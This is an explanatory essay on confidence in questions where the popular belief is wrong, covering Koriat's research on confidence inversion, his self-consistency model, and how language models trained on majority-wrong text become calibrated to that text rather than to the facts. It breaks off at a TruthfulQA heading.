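# Language model confidence on questions where the popular belief is wrong

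## What does it mean to be confident about a question most people get wrong?

The psychologist Asher Koriat uses "Is Sydney or Canberra the capital of Australia?" as an example of a typical question in research on confidence (*Confidence judgments*, 2019). The answer is Canberra, but Sydney is tempting because it is larger and more famous. Respondents pick a city and then say how likely they are to be right. People are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but Koriat found in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018) that they are more confident in their wrong answers on questions that most people get wrong.

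Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, which contains common errors as well as common knowledge. On questions most people get wrong, is a model also more confident in wrong answers than in right ones? How does training on majority opinion affect whether a model's answers are true? Can any method identify the true answer when only a minority of people give it?

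### Classes of question

Suppose 100 people answer the Australian question and 70 choose Sydney. The question is then *consensually wrong* for those people, because most of them choose the same wrong answer. If 70 had chosen Canberra, it would be *consensually correct*. If they had split 52 to 48, it would be *non-consensual*, because neither answer would have a clear majority. The threshold for a clear majority is a statistical choice. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) had 41 respondents and required at least 28 to agree, a majority that pure guessing would produce less than one time in twenty.

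The 70 people who choose Sydney are hypothetical, and some real groups do much better. On *What is the capital city of Australia?*, a page of the quiz site GlobalQuiz, 81% of 7,257 players from Poland chose Canberra, as did 95% of the 72 players from Australia. People who play geography quizzes for fun don't represent the public well, but for them the question is consensually correct. The behavioral scientist Drazen Prelec (2017) gives a documented case of the opposite class. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most respondents say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most respondents do correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

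A question's class therefore depends on who is answering it. Nelson and Narens (1980) asked 270 American students which country uses the yen, and 73% answered Japan. *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms* (Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) reports that 134 of 294 students in Spain answered Japan and 133 answered China. The question was consensually correct in the American sample and non-consensual in the Spanish one. The respondents' age also matters. *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* (Coane and Umanath, 2021) describes a set of questions that younger adults answered correctly about 35% of the time and older adults more than 60% of the time.

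A question that most people fail may simply be hard. To be consensually wrong, it needs a false answer that many people share. If a question has two options, everyone who gets it wrong chooses the same answer, but on an open question people can give many different wrong answers or none. In *General knowledge norms*, Wertgen and Richter (2023) put 356 open questions to German-speaking respondents, mostly students, and scored 45,638 responses as incorrect. Only about 36% of those responses named a wrong answer; the rest were failures to answer.

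A question can belong to one class for people and another for models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that tasks hard for people can be easy for models, and that models can struggle with mundane tasks. In a sample output in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital. If most models do the same, the question is consensually correct for models, even if it is not for a given group of people.

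A model can also get a question wrong that most people would get right. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces a small model's answer when asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. The model wrote several sentences of reasoning and settled on Petersham, a suburb some kilometers from the building. Few people would miss this question, because it contains its own answer. But one reply from a small model doesn't make the question consensually wrong for models, since most of them would have to make the same error.

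### How a language model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, and split the rest among thousands of other tokens. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures favor the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

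These probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web and books. At each position the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. This step doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so the model learns from a sentence that calls Sydney the capital of Australia in the same way as from one that names Canberra.

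*Post-training* turns a pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies. They also score replies that the model writes and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check against a known answer. Post-training can therefore shift the model's probabilities toward the truth or toward whatever the raters like.

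Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning as well as on the question. Once a model has written "so it must be Sydney", the probability of "Sydney" as the next word of the answer may be close to 1, even if the model would answer "Canberra" on a fresh attempt.

### Three measures of a model's confidence

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes, what it writes about its own certainty, or how often it gives the same answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts existing methods that need no extra training along these lines.

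*Answer probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the text of an answer. If "Canberra" consists of two tokens, "Can" and "berra", the model's probability for the whole word is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, for instance 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49. Each additional token multiplies the result by another number below 1, so long answers score lower than short ones simply because of their length. Some researchers correct for this, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists both raw and length-corrected versions among the measures in use. Two-option questions mostly avoid this problem, because the researcher can label the cities (a) and (b) and compare the probabilities of the two letters. If the model gives 0.57 to "a" and 0.38 to "b", dividing each by their sum yields 0.60 and 0.40. The main obstacle to using answer probability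 is that companies selling access to a model often reveal few or none of its probabilities.

*Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that the model reports in words or numbers. Researchers need only a prompt to get it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses one that begins "Provide the probability that your answer is correct", with variants that change the scale or replace "probability" with "confidence". Researchers can ask for the model's confidence along with its answer, or show it a finished answer and ask how likely that answer is to be true.

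When a model is asked how confident it is, the number it gives is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has therefore learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. This is a fair worry about pretraining, but it applies less to post-training, where developers can reward a model for reporting confidence that matches how often it is right.

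One technique combines stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a number with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75 and 8 as 0.85. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.4 and "8" a probability of 0.6, its confidence is the weighted average, 0.81. Because these are probabilities of digits in a confidence report, the result is a refined form of stated confidence and does not directly measure the probability of an answer such as "Canberra".

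*Sampling agreement* is the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that match. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, take the model's first answer, draw three more, and compute the fraction of the three that match the first, so the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The machine-learning literature often calls this measure self-consistency, which is easy to confuse with Koriat's self-consistency model, a theory of human confidence. Definitions also vary. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* finds the most common of the repeated answers, then averages the stated confidence attached to it.

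The three measures can give different values for the same answer. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3, and answers in one token without reasoning first, about 70% of its answers at temperature 1 will be Sydney. At temperature 0.5, the software squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which raises Sydney's share to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. At temperature 0, every answer is Sydney, so sampling agreement reaches 100% while the model's answer probability is still 0.7. If asked how sure it is, the model might write 95% or 60%, since nothing in the way it generates text forces that number to match either of the other two.

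### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items*, treats them as independent. For example, on a ten-question test, a respondent who gets seven right and says "70%" every time has perfect calibration but no resolution. Another who also gets seven right, but says "100%" on those seven and "90%" on the three errors, has perfect resolution but is overconfident, with an average confidence of 97% and a score of 70%.

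Suppose a third respondent, either a person or a model, gives five answers at 80% confidence, of which four are right, and five at 60%, of which three are right. The respondent's average confidence and score are both 70%. The respondent is also perfectly calibrated on these answers, because confidence matches accuracy at each level. This is the stricter standard that Michael and colleagues describe, under which answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

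Suppose, though, that three of the ten questions are consensually wrong for people. On the capital of Australia our respondent says Sydney, at 80%. On the other two, the respondent gives one wrong answer and one right answer, both at 60%. Sorting the ten answers by class gives this:

| Class of question | Right answers | Average confidence | Average when right | Average when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
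| Consensually correct | 6 of 7 | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Consensually wrong | 1 of 3 | 67% | 60% | 70% |
| All ten | 7 of 10 | 70% | 71% | 67% |

*Confidence inversion* is higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones within a class of questions, and the respondent shows it on the consensually wrong questions. The inversion isn't visible in the bottom row because too little confidence on the seven ordinary questions offsets too much on the other three, and the seven also outweigh the three in the comparison of right with wrong answers. It would be even harder to see on a test of a thousand questions with thirty consensually wrong ones, so anyone looking for it has to sort the questions first.

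Two common measures of resolution pair each right answer with each wrong one. The ten answers above make 21 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 of them, the wrong answer in 3, and 10 are ties. The *gamma correlation*, common in psychology, ignores ties, which gives (8 − 3) / (8 + 3) = 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no resolution. *AUROC*, common in machine learning, counts a tie as half, so it is (8 + 5) / 21 = 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no resolution. For the three consensually wrong questions alone, gamma is −1 and AUROC is 0.25. Both values indicate higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but they are very unreliable because they come from only two pairs.

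Inversion is also harder to measure in one model than in a crowd. In a crowd, one question can be enough, because a researcher can compare the average confidence of the 70 people who say Sydney with that of the 30 who say Canberra. A model that answers Sydney every time gives no right answers to compare with its wrong ones. The researcher has to compare its right and wrong answers across many questions of the same class, or put the question to many models. Answer probability gives a number for both cities at once, but these numbers can't replace that comparison. A model that picks the likelier of two options always puts more than half of the probability on its pick, whether it is right or wrong, so a higher number for Sydney than for Canberra shows only which answer the model favors.

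## Why are people surer of the wrong answer on such questions?

Koriat found the reversal while studying how people guess the meaning of foreign words. Participants in a 1975 experiment saw pairs of opposites from languages they did not speak, such as "chou" and "mei", and had to say which word meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also rated each guess from 1 (a wild guess) to 4 (reasonably likely to be right). Guesses with higher ratings were right more often, with 54% correct at a rating of 1 and 66% at a rating of 4.

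Some of the words came from languages such as Yoruba. How could people who had never heard of a language tell their better guesses from their worse ones?

The participants did better than chance, so the right translation was usually also the popular one, and their ratings might have followed popularity rather than correctness. To separate the two, Koriat ran a second experiment in 1976 that included many word pairs people tend to mistranslate in the same way. Right guesses had the higher ratings on pairs that most participants got right, but wrong guesses had the higher ratings on pairs that most got wrong. Where participants had no clear favorite, their ratings were unrelated to whether they were right.

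### The same test with general knowledge

Guessing at Yoruba is different from answering questions on things one has learned about, so in 2008 Koriat repeated the comparison with general-knowledge questions. Forty-one psychology students at the University of Haifa answered 105 questions, each with two short options. One question was whether Judy Garland or Greta Garbo played Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The students typed their confidence in each answer, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain). Koriat took some questions from earlier research on misleading items and ran pretests to find more. About 10% of the students were right on the question with the fewest correct answers.

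For these students, 35 questions were consensually correct, 13 were consensually wrong and 57 were non-consensual:

| Class of question | Questions | Share of answers right | Average confidence | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | 0.47 |
| Non-consensual | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | 0.04 |
| Consensually wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

A gamma of 0.47 means that when a student's confidence differed between a right answer and a wrong one, the student was more confident in the right answer nearly three-quarters of the time. With a gamma of −0.24, this happened only about 38% of the time. The gamma of 0.04 for the non-consensual questions is indistinguishable from zero.

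The students were badly calibrated on the consensually wrong questions, where their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 46 percentage points. That gap alone doesn't establish confidence inversion, because they could have been equally overconfident in their right and wrong answers. *When Are Two Heads Better Than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) reports that the students' confidence on these questions averaged 70.6% when they were wrong and 65.9% when they were right. On consensually correct questions, it averaged 66.8% when they were wrong and 80.5% when they were right. Of the 39 students whose answers allowed the comparison, 29 showed the inversion. Across all 105 questions, gamma was 0.24, which hides the inversion.

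The inversion is also smaller than the ordinary pattern, at about 5 points against 14. The wrong majorities were smaller than the right ones, but the difference remained when Koriat matched each of the 13 consensually wrong questions with a consensually correct one that had a majority of about the same size. The confidence gap between popular and unpopular answers was still 15.8 points on the consensually correct questions and only 4.8 on the consensually wrong ones, so confidence must depend on more than popularity. One likely reason is that some people know the answer. A participant in one of Koriat's experiments, for example, was completely confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia because they had lived there. Such people raise the majority's confidence when the majority is right and the minority's confidence when the majority is wrong.

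Ignorance doesn't explain why people are surer of the wrong answer on these questions. When Koriat split the students into a weaker half, who got 53% of the questions right, and a stronger half, who got 63%, both halves showed the same pattern.

The students also chose the more popular answer faster than the less popular one, both on the consensually correct questions, where it was right, and on the consensually wrong questions, where it was wrong. In every class, they were more confident in their fast answers than in their slow ones. Treating an easy decision as a sign of being right is sensible because it works on most questions, but the students had no way of noticing when it didn't.

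After a short break, the students answered all the questions again. They repeated 86% of their popular answers but only 77% of their unpopular ones, and on consensually wrong questions they repeated wrong answers more often than right ones. Their first-round confidence averaged 72.5% in answers they later repeated and 56.4% in answers they changed. Individuals are thus more likely to repeat an answer that is popular in their group, and Koriat's theory starts from this link.

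### The self-consistency model

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) compares a person answering a question to a statistician drawing a sample. The sample is the considerations that come to mind, which for the Australian question might be the Opera House, the 2000 Olympics, or a half-remembered lesson about a planned city. Some considerations are arguments, while others are only images or a feeling that a name is familiar. The model assumes that each question has a pool of considerations, and that people with similar experience share it.

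Each person draws only a few considerations from the pool, and different people draw different ones. Each consideration favors one of the two answers, and all count equally. The person chooses the answer that most of the sample favors, and is more confident when the majority is larger. Koriat usually sets the sample size at seven. People asked to write down their reasons list only about three per question, but Koriat assumes that much of what comes to mind is hard to put into words.

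Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favor Sydney and that everyone draws seven. The binomial distribution, which gives the chances of each number of heads in seven tosses of a biased coin, also gives the share of people who draw each kind of sample:

| Considerations for Sydney | Considerations for Canberra | Share of people | Answer | Agreement in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
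| 7 | 0 | 8.2% | Sydney | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 24.7% | Sydney | 86% |
| 5 | 2 | 31.8% | Sydney | 71% |
| 4 | 3 | 22.7% | Sydney | 57% |
| 3 | 4 | 9.7% | Canberra | 57% |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5% | Canberra | 71% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.4% | Canberra | 86% |
| 0 | 7 | 0.02% | Canberra | 100% |

About 87% of people answer Sydney and 13% answer Canberra. On average, 74% of the considerations sampled by those who answer Sydney support their answer, compared with 61% for those who answer Canberra. The second group's share is lower because its members happened to draw untypical samples, most of which favor Canberra only narrowly, and not because they are more cautious or more honest about their doubts. More than three-quarters of them drew four considerations for Canberra and three for Sydney.

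This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. If the question were about the capital of France and 70% of the pool favored Paris, every number in the table would be the same, but people would be surer of the right answer. Koriat makes this comparison, arguing that the same process makes people confident about both Sydney and Paris. On this view, we don't need to explain a special mistake in judging confidence, because whatever leads people to choose the wrong answer also makes them sure of it.

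Koriat measures agreement with a slightly different index, 1 − √(*pq*), where *p* and *q* are the shares of the sample that favor each answer. The square root is the sample's standard deviation, which measures how mixed the sample is. The index is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous sample, and a sample of six against one scores 1 − √(6/7 × 1/7) = 0.65. In the Australian example, it averages 0.61 for people who answer Sydney and 0.52 for people who answer Canberra. These are lower than 74% and 61%, but the theory depends on the order, which is the same. Neither measure is meant to match the percentages that people type.

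The model also predicts that confidence in the popular answer will rise as the majority grows, and that confidence in the unpopular answer will hardly change. If the share of the pool that favors Sydney rises from 70% to 90%, the average agreement behind Sydney rises from 74% to 90%, while the agreement behind Canberra falls only from 61% to 58%. When Koriat reanalyzed the 2008 experiment, the correlation between confidence and the size of the majority was 0.51 for popular answers and only 0.08 for unpopular ones.

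Something similar should happen when one person answers the same question repeatedly, because they draw a new sample each time. In an unpublished study from 1981, three students took the same test of 84 foreign word pairs 20 times, usually on successive days. All three were more confident when they gave their usual answer than when they gave their less usual one, by about 2, 4 and 6 points. Repeating the test in this way is the human counterpart of checking how often a language model's sampled answers agree. The result also counts against the explanation that people with a minority view hesitate because they sense that others disagree, since each student was departing only from her own usual answer. Koriat found the same pattern when people judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, where social pressure is hard to imagine.

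The theory may also explain overconfidence in general. If people's confidence reflects how consistently they would give the same answer, it will usually be too high as an estimate of accuracy, because people can consistently give a wrong answer. In a set of 36 knowledge questions that Koriat selected from the 2008 experiment, confidence was 12.4 points higher than accuracy but 3.4 points lower than the share of answers that agreed with the majority.

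Koriat's model predicts that questions with large majorities produce high confidence in the popular answer and slightly low confidence in the unpopular one, so the two should be negatively correlated across questions. In the 2008 data, the correlation was instead strongly positive, at 0.69. Some questions make people confident whichever answer they choose. Koriat responded by adding a second factor, the amount that a question brings to mind, because people trust a large sample more than a small one. This is plausible, and people were indeed more confident on questions about familiar things, but he added it after seeing the data. The model also simplifies by weighting all considerations equally, whereas the participant who had lived in Canberra surely gave that experience more weight than any number of thoughts about the Opera House.

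### Cues and trick questions

The best-known rival theory, "probabilistic mental models", ties confidence more closely to knowledge of the world. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed it in 1991. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger. As Koriat describes the theory, the person goes through cues one at a time, such as whether a city is a state capital or has a famous soccer team, until a cue favors one city, and then chooses that city. The person's confidence is the cue's *validity*, meaning how often it has pointed to the right answer in the person's experience. If the city with a famous soccer team is the larger one in 80% of such pairs, the person will be 80% confident and, over many typical questions, right 80% of the time.

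The theory can account for confident errors about Australia. A country's best-known city is often its capital, as in France, Britain and Japan, so fame is a valid cue that fails here. The theory can also explain why confidence follows popularity from one question to the next, since a cue that seems highly valid will both attract most people and make them confident. Koriat argues that it has more trouble explaining why confidence differs between two people who answer the same question differently. Each reports the validity of a single cue, and it isn't obvious why the minority's cue should usually be the weaker one. But Koriat concedes that earlier theories could be adapted to make the same predictions, although nobody had done so. A version in which people reach the unpopular answer through weaker cues would fit the data well. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the pattern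 than for the sampling process proposed to explain it.

Gigerenzer and others also argued that psychologists who study confidence like tricky questions, and that a test full of them will make people look overconfident. Several studies that drew their questions at random from a well-defined domain found much less overconfidence or none, though others still found some. The objection applies fully to the 2008 experiment, which included misleading questions on purpose. Of its 105 questions, 13 were consensually wrong, but we can't infer from this how often people meet such questions in life. Koriat accepts that we can also infer little about the real world from the experiment's overall correlation.

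Koriat also tested randomly drawn questions, in an experiment described in the supplement to the 2012 *Two Heads* paper. Sixty students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or the larger population. Among the pairs that not everyone got right, the students who answered correctly were more confident on 78 of 87 area questions and 72 of 80 population questions. Those who answered wrongly were more confident on only about a tenth of the questions.

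Koriat argues that trick questions are the only way to find out whether confidence follows the truth or popularity. On ordinary questions the true answer is also the popular one, so a person who could sense the truth and a person who could sense only popularity would give identical results. This argument seems right. Testing a claim about how confidence works requires some questions where the true and popular answers differ, even if such questions are rare. Their rarity would matter for a claim about how often confidence misleads people.

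Koriat's second reply is that a representative sample of questions about the world isn't a representative sample of what people think about. That depends on the news they have seen, recent events and what they already believe. Koriat's example is a person with strong anti-Muslim attitudes who always remembers terrorist attacks when thinking of Muslims. Because these memories all agree, they strengthen the person's conviction, but their agreement isn't evidence about Muslims in general. If much of life is like this, such one-sided sets of memories may be more common than questions drawn at random from an atlas would suggest. This is a conjecture, because Koriat doesn't measure how common they are.

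### Choosing the more confident of two people

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat tested the rule of believing the more confident person when two people disagree. Participants answered alone and never met. Koriat then paired people with similar scores and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer. Before comparing their confidence, Koriat rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. This kept habitually confident people from always deciding their pair's answer.

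The main test used drawings. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area, and Koriat included pairs of drawings that fool most people. The other tests used the random pairs of countries and the questions from 2008. This table shows the share of right answers in each:

| Questions | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
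|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, by area (random pairs) | 78.4% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Countries, by population (random pairs) | 79.7% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines and shapes, consensually correct | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes, consensually wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |
| 2008 questions, consensually correct | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| 2008 questions, consensually wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

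Following the more confident member of a pair worked better than relying on even the better member alone, both on random questions and on questions most people get right. On questions most people get wrong, it did worse than either member alone, and following the less confident person would have worked better. The evidence for this harm is stronger for the drawings than for the knowledge questions, where Koriat reports that the drop from 23.1% to 19.2% was small enough to be due to chance.

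In Koriat's example, if two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, the surer one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is probably wrong. An outsider who doesn't know the answer can't tell these cases apart, and so can't use confidence alone to identify when a minority is correct. In the surprisingly popular method, respondents also predict how others will answer.

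Discussing a question can make people less accurate and more confident in their errors when the popular answer is wrong. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat had 40 pairs of students judge statements about geography, first alone, then together after a discussion, and then alone again. One false statement was "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". People tend to imagine South America directly below North America, when most of it lies well to the east. On statements that most students judged incorrectly, accuracy fell from 34% alone to 21% together, and was only 26% when they answered alone again. Their confidence in their joint errors was 84%, up from 80% before the discussion. On statements that most students judged correctly, discussion raised accuracy from 79% to 89%.

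The more confident partner got their way in about 65% of the disagreements, not counting ties. That alone would not explain the loss of accuracy, because across this experiment and a parallel one with line drawings, joint answers to questions where the popular answer is wrong were worse than the more confident partner's answers would have been. Koriat suggests that the partners pooled their considerations. When both people draw on the same set of considerations, and most of those favor the wrong answer, their larger combined sample is even more likely to favor it.

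Discussion can lead people to the right answer when someone can demonstrate it. A 2014 study by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, which Koriat discusses, used reasoning problems of this kind. Many participants who heard a good argument switched to the right answer, however confident they had been in their own. Groups also tended to adopt the right answer even when the member who proposed it was less confident than the others. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show a partner why the solution is right, but two students can't work out the capital of Australia by talking, or check where Lima is without a map.

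The 2015 experiments also tested the inversion again. It was clear in the students' individual answers about geography, with a gamma of −0.28 on consensually wrong statements, but weaker for line drawings, where gamma was −0.13 and could have been zero. Other laboratories have found the inversion in memory for sentences. In a 2006 study by Brewer and Sampaio that Koriat cites, participants had to recognize sentences they had read, some of which invited a false memory. On these deceptive sentences, they rated their confidence at 5.8 out of 7 when wrong and 5.0 when right. On ordinary sentences, they rated it at 4.8 when wrong and 5.4 when right. Three of the seven studies that Koriat lists as showing the pattern come from other researchers.

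### Kind and wicked questions

Later researchers have asked how to use confidence when nobody knows whether most people get a question right. In *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues call questions "kind" when most people answer them correctly and "wicked" when most people answer them wrongly. They studied people who answer the same question twice with different levels of confidence, and examined whether such a person should go with the higher level or the average of the two.

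They scored each policy by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose someone wrongly answers Sydney with 60% confidence and, a week later, with 80%. The higher figure scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the average, 70%, scores 0.49. If the answer were right, the higher figure would score 0.04 and the average 0.09. Averaging therefore lowers the score by 0.15 when the person is wrong and raises it by 0.05 when the person is right. With these figures, taking the higher one gives a better expected score only for someone who is right more than three-quarters of the time.

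In simulations, Litvinova and colleagues found that taking the higher confidence beat averaging only on questions that people got right more than 60% of the time. On questions with a 20% success rate and two unrelated judgments, taking the higher confidence worsened the Brier score by 0.09, while averaging improved it by about 0.03. Averaging also did better on three sets of real data, which included Koriat's lines and shapes and a set of general-knowledge questions, some of them wicked. Since people usually can't tell a wicked question from a kind one, Litvinova and colleagues recommend averaging as the default. Averaging limits the penalty for a confident error but doesn't correct it, so the person in the example still answers Sydney, now with 70% confidence.

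## What does a model learn from text in which the popular belief is wrong?

Koriat traces people's confident errors to a shared pool of considerations, most of which favor the wrong answer. For a language model, the closest equivalent to that pool is its training text. Pretraining teaches the model to predict that text, and if most passages about a question give the same false answer, the best prediction is that the next one will too.

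### The training objective

Developers measure how badly a model predicts with the *cross-entropy loss*. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it for whole texts as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)],

where p̂(x) is the model's probability for a text x, and E is the average over texts drawn from the training distribution. A text that the model thought likely adds almost nothing to the loss, while one that it thought nearly impossible adds a lot.

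Suppose the training text contains 100 passages that begin "The capital of Australia is". Seventy continue with "Sydney" and 30 with "Canberra". If the model gives Sydney a probability of q and Canberra the rest, its average loss on the next word is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Probability of Sydney | Probability of Canberra | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
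| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), or q = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model toward the proportions in the text, and a model that is almost certain of the truth has the worst score in the table.

At temperature 0, the trained model always answers Sydney. On 100 questions with the same split, it would give 100 wrong answers, each with a probability of 70%. That 70% is exactly right as a forecast of the answer in the next passage, so the model is calibrated to its training text but not to the facts.

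Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce this kind of calibration. If scaling all of a model's higher probabilities up or down by a common factor would improve its predictions, the loss isn't yet at a minimum, and further training will correct this. Their proofs assume that the training text contains no errors, in which case a model calibrated to the text is also calibrated to the facts. They reprint a chart showing that, before post-training, GPT-4's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. We should expect that match if the text is right about most of the questions, even if it is wrong about a minority.

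### Shared errors and scattered errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models trained on contradictory text match the proportions in that text or favor the truth. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, a single false rule produced every error of a given type, while in another the errors were random. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution as much probability as all the possible wrong ones combined.

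When the errors all followed a single false rule, models of up to 86 million parameters favored the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the time, and models of up to 3 billion did so 49.3% to 50.7% of the time. The smaller models fell below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model favored the correct solution 59.0% of the time, but models below that size showed no such preference. Training thus gave correct solutions a modest advantage only when the errors varied.

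When the false rule was also more common, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons with three false solutions for every two correct ones, and in 90% with four for every one. Krestnikov also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names consistently, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of new pairs.

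A consensually wrong question is by definition one on which people share the same wrong answer. When the wrong answers vary, the correct answer can be the most common one even if most passages are wrong. Suppose that 40 passages name Canberra as Australia's capital and 20 each name Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A model that picks the likeliest answer will say Canberra, although 60% of the passages are wrong.

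These experiments come closest to testing the argument directly, but they have limits. In one arrangement, where the false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct solution kept 55.6% of the probability, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones. In addition, the name-swapping left little in the altered paragraphs to contradict the new names, whereas the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital sits among many true statements that don't fit it, such as reports from the parliament in Canberra. A large model might use such connections to favor the truth, and Krestnikov's design can't show whether it does.

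Models also make errors when the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model must get some facts wrong if it can't work them out from the text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates.

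Popular misconceptions are a different problem because the training text discusses them often. Kalai and colleagues class them as "garbage in, garbage out" and don't analyze them formally, because they consider the mechanism obvious. Their theorems therefore cover errors of ignorance, which usually scatter across different wrong answers, and have little bearing on a false answer that the text repeats.

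### Why text is not a poll

Most of the text about a question can be right even when the question is consensually wrong for people. If 70% of people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the share of passages with that error could still be much lower. Most people who believe it never write it down, because the subject seldom comes up and they take the answer for granted. The people who do write about Australia's capital include many encyclopedia editors, journalists and residents of Canberra.

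Famous myths also attract corrections. An article explaining that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis has to mention the claim before denying it, so a model trained on the article learns both the claim and the denial, along with the phrases that usually introduce each. If an error were widespread but too uninteresting for anyone to correct, there would be no such articles to train on, and a model might be more likely to repeat that error than a famous myth.

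A false idea can also be more common in text than among people's beliefs. Hardly anyone thinks that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories, but robots follow them in a great deal of writing. All of this is argument without data, and testing it would require polling people on a set of questions and counting the answers to the same questions in the training text.

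There is better evidence that frequency has some effect. *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that models were usually more accurate and more confident when the two names in a fact appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. In an exploratory analysis, *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were less likely to classify a statement as false when its estimated frequency was higher. Both results are correlations, and neither study counted occurrences in the models' training text.

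The proportions also depend on where a passage comes from. Suppose that 30 of the 100 passages about Australia come from reference works and 70 come from forum posts, and that 27 of the reference passages name Canberra but only 3 of the forum posts do. Overall, 30% of the passages are right, as before. A model that can recognize the two styles minimizes its average loss by giving Canberra a probability of 90% after encyclopedia-like text and 4% after forum-like text. This cuts the loss from 0.61 to 0.22. The model then has no single belief about the capital, and its answer depends on what kind of document it seems to be continuing.

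Krestnikov cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting texts tended to adopt the version in the more formal text. Wording has a smaller effect in finished chat models. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that fifteen models judged statements more accurately when the prompt contained a phrase such as "I know" (92.1%) than when it didn't (85.7%).

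### TruthfulQA

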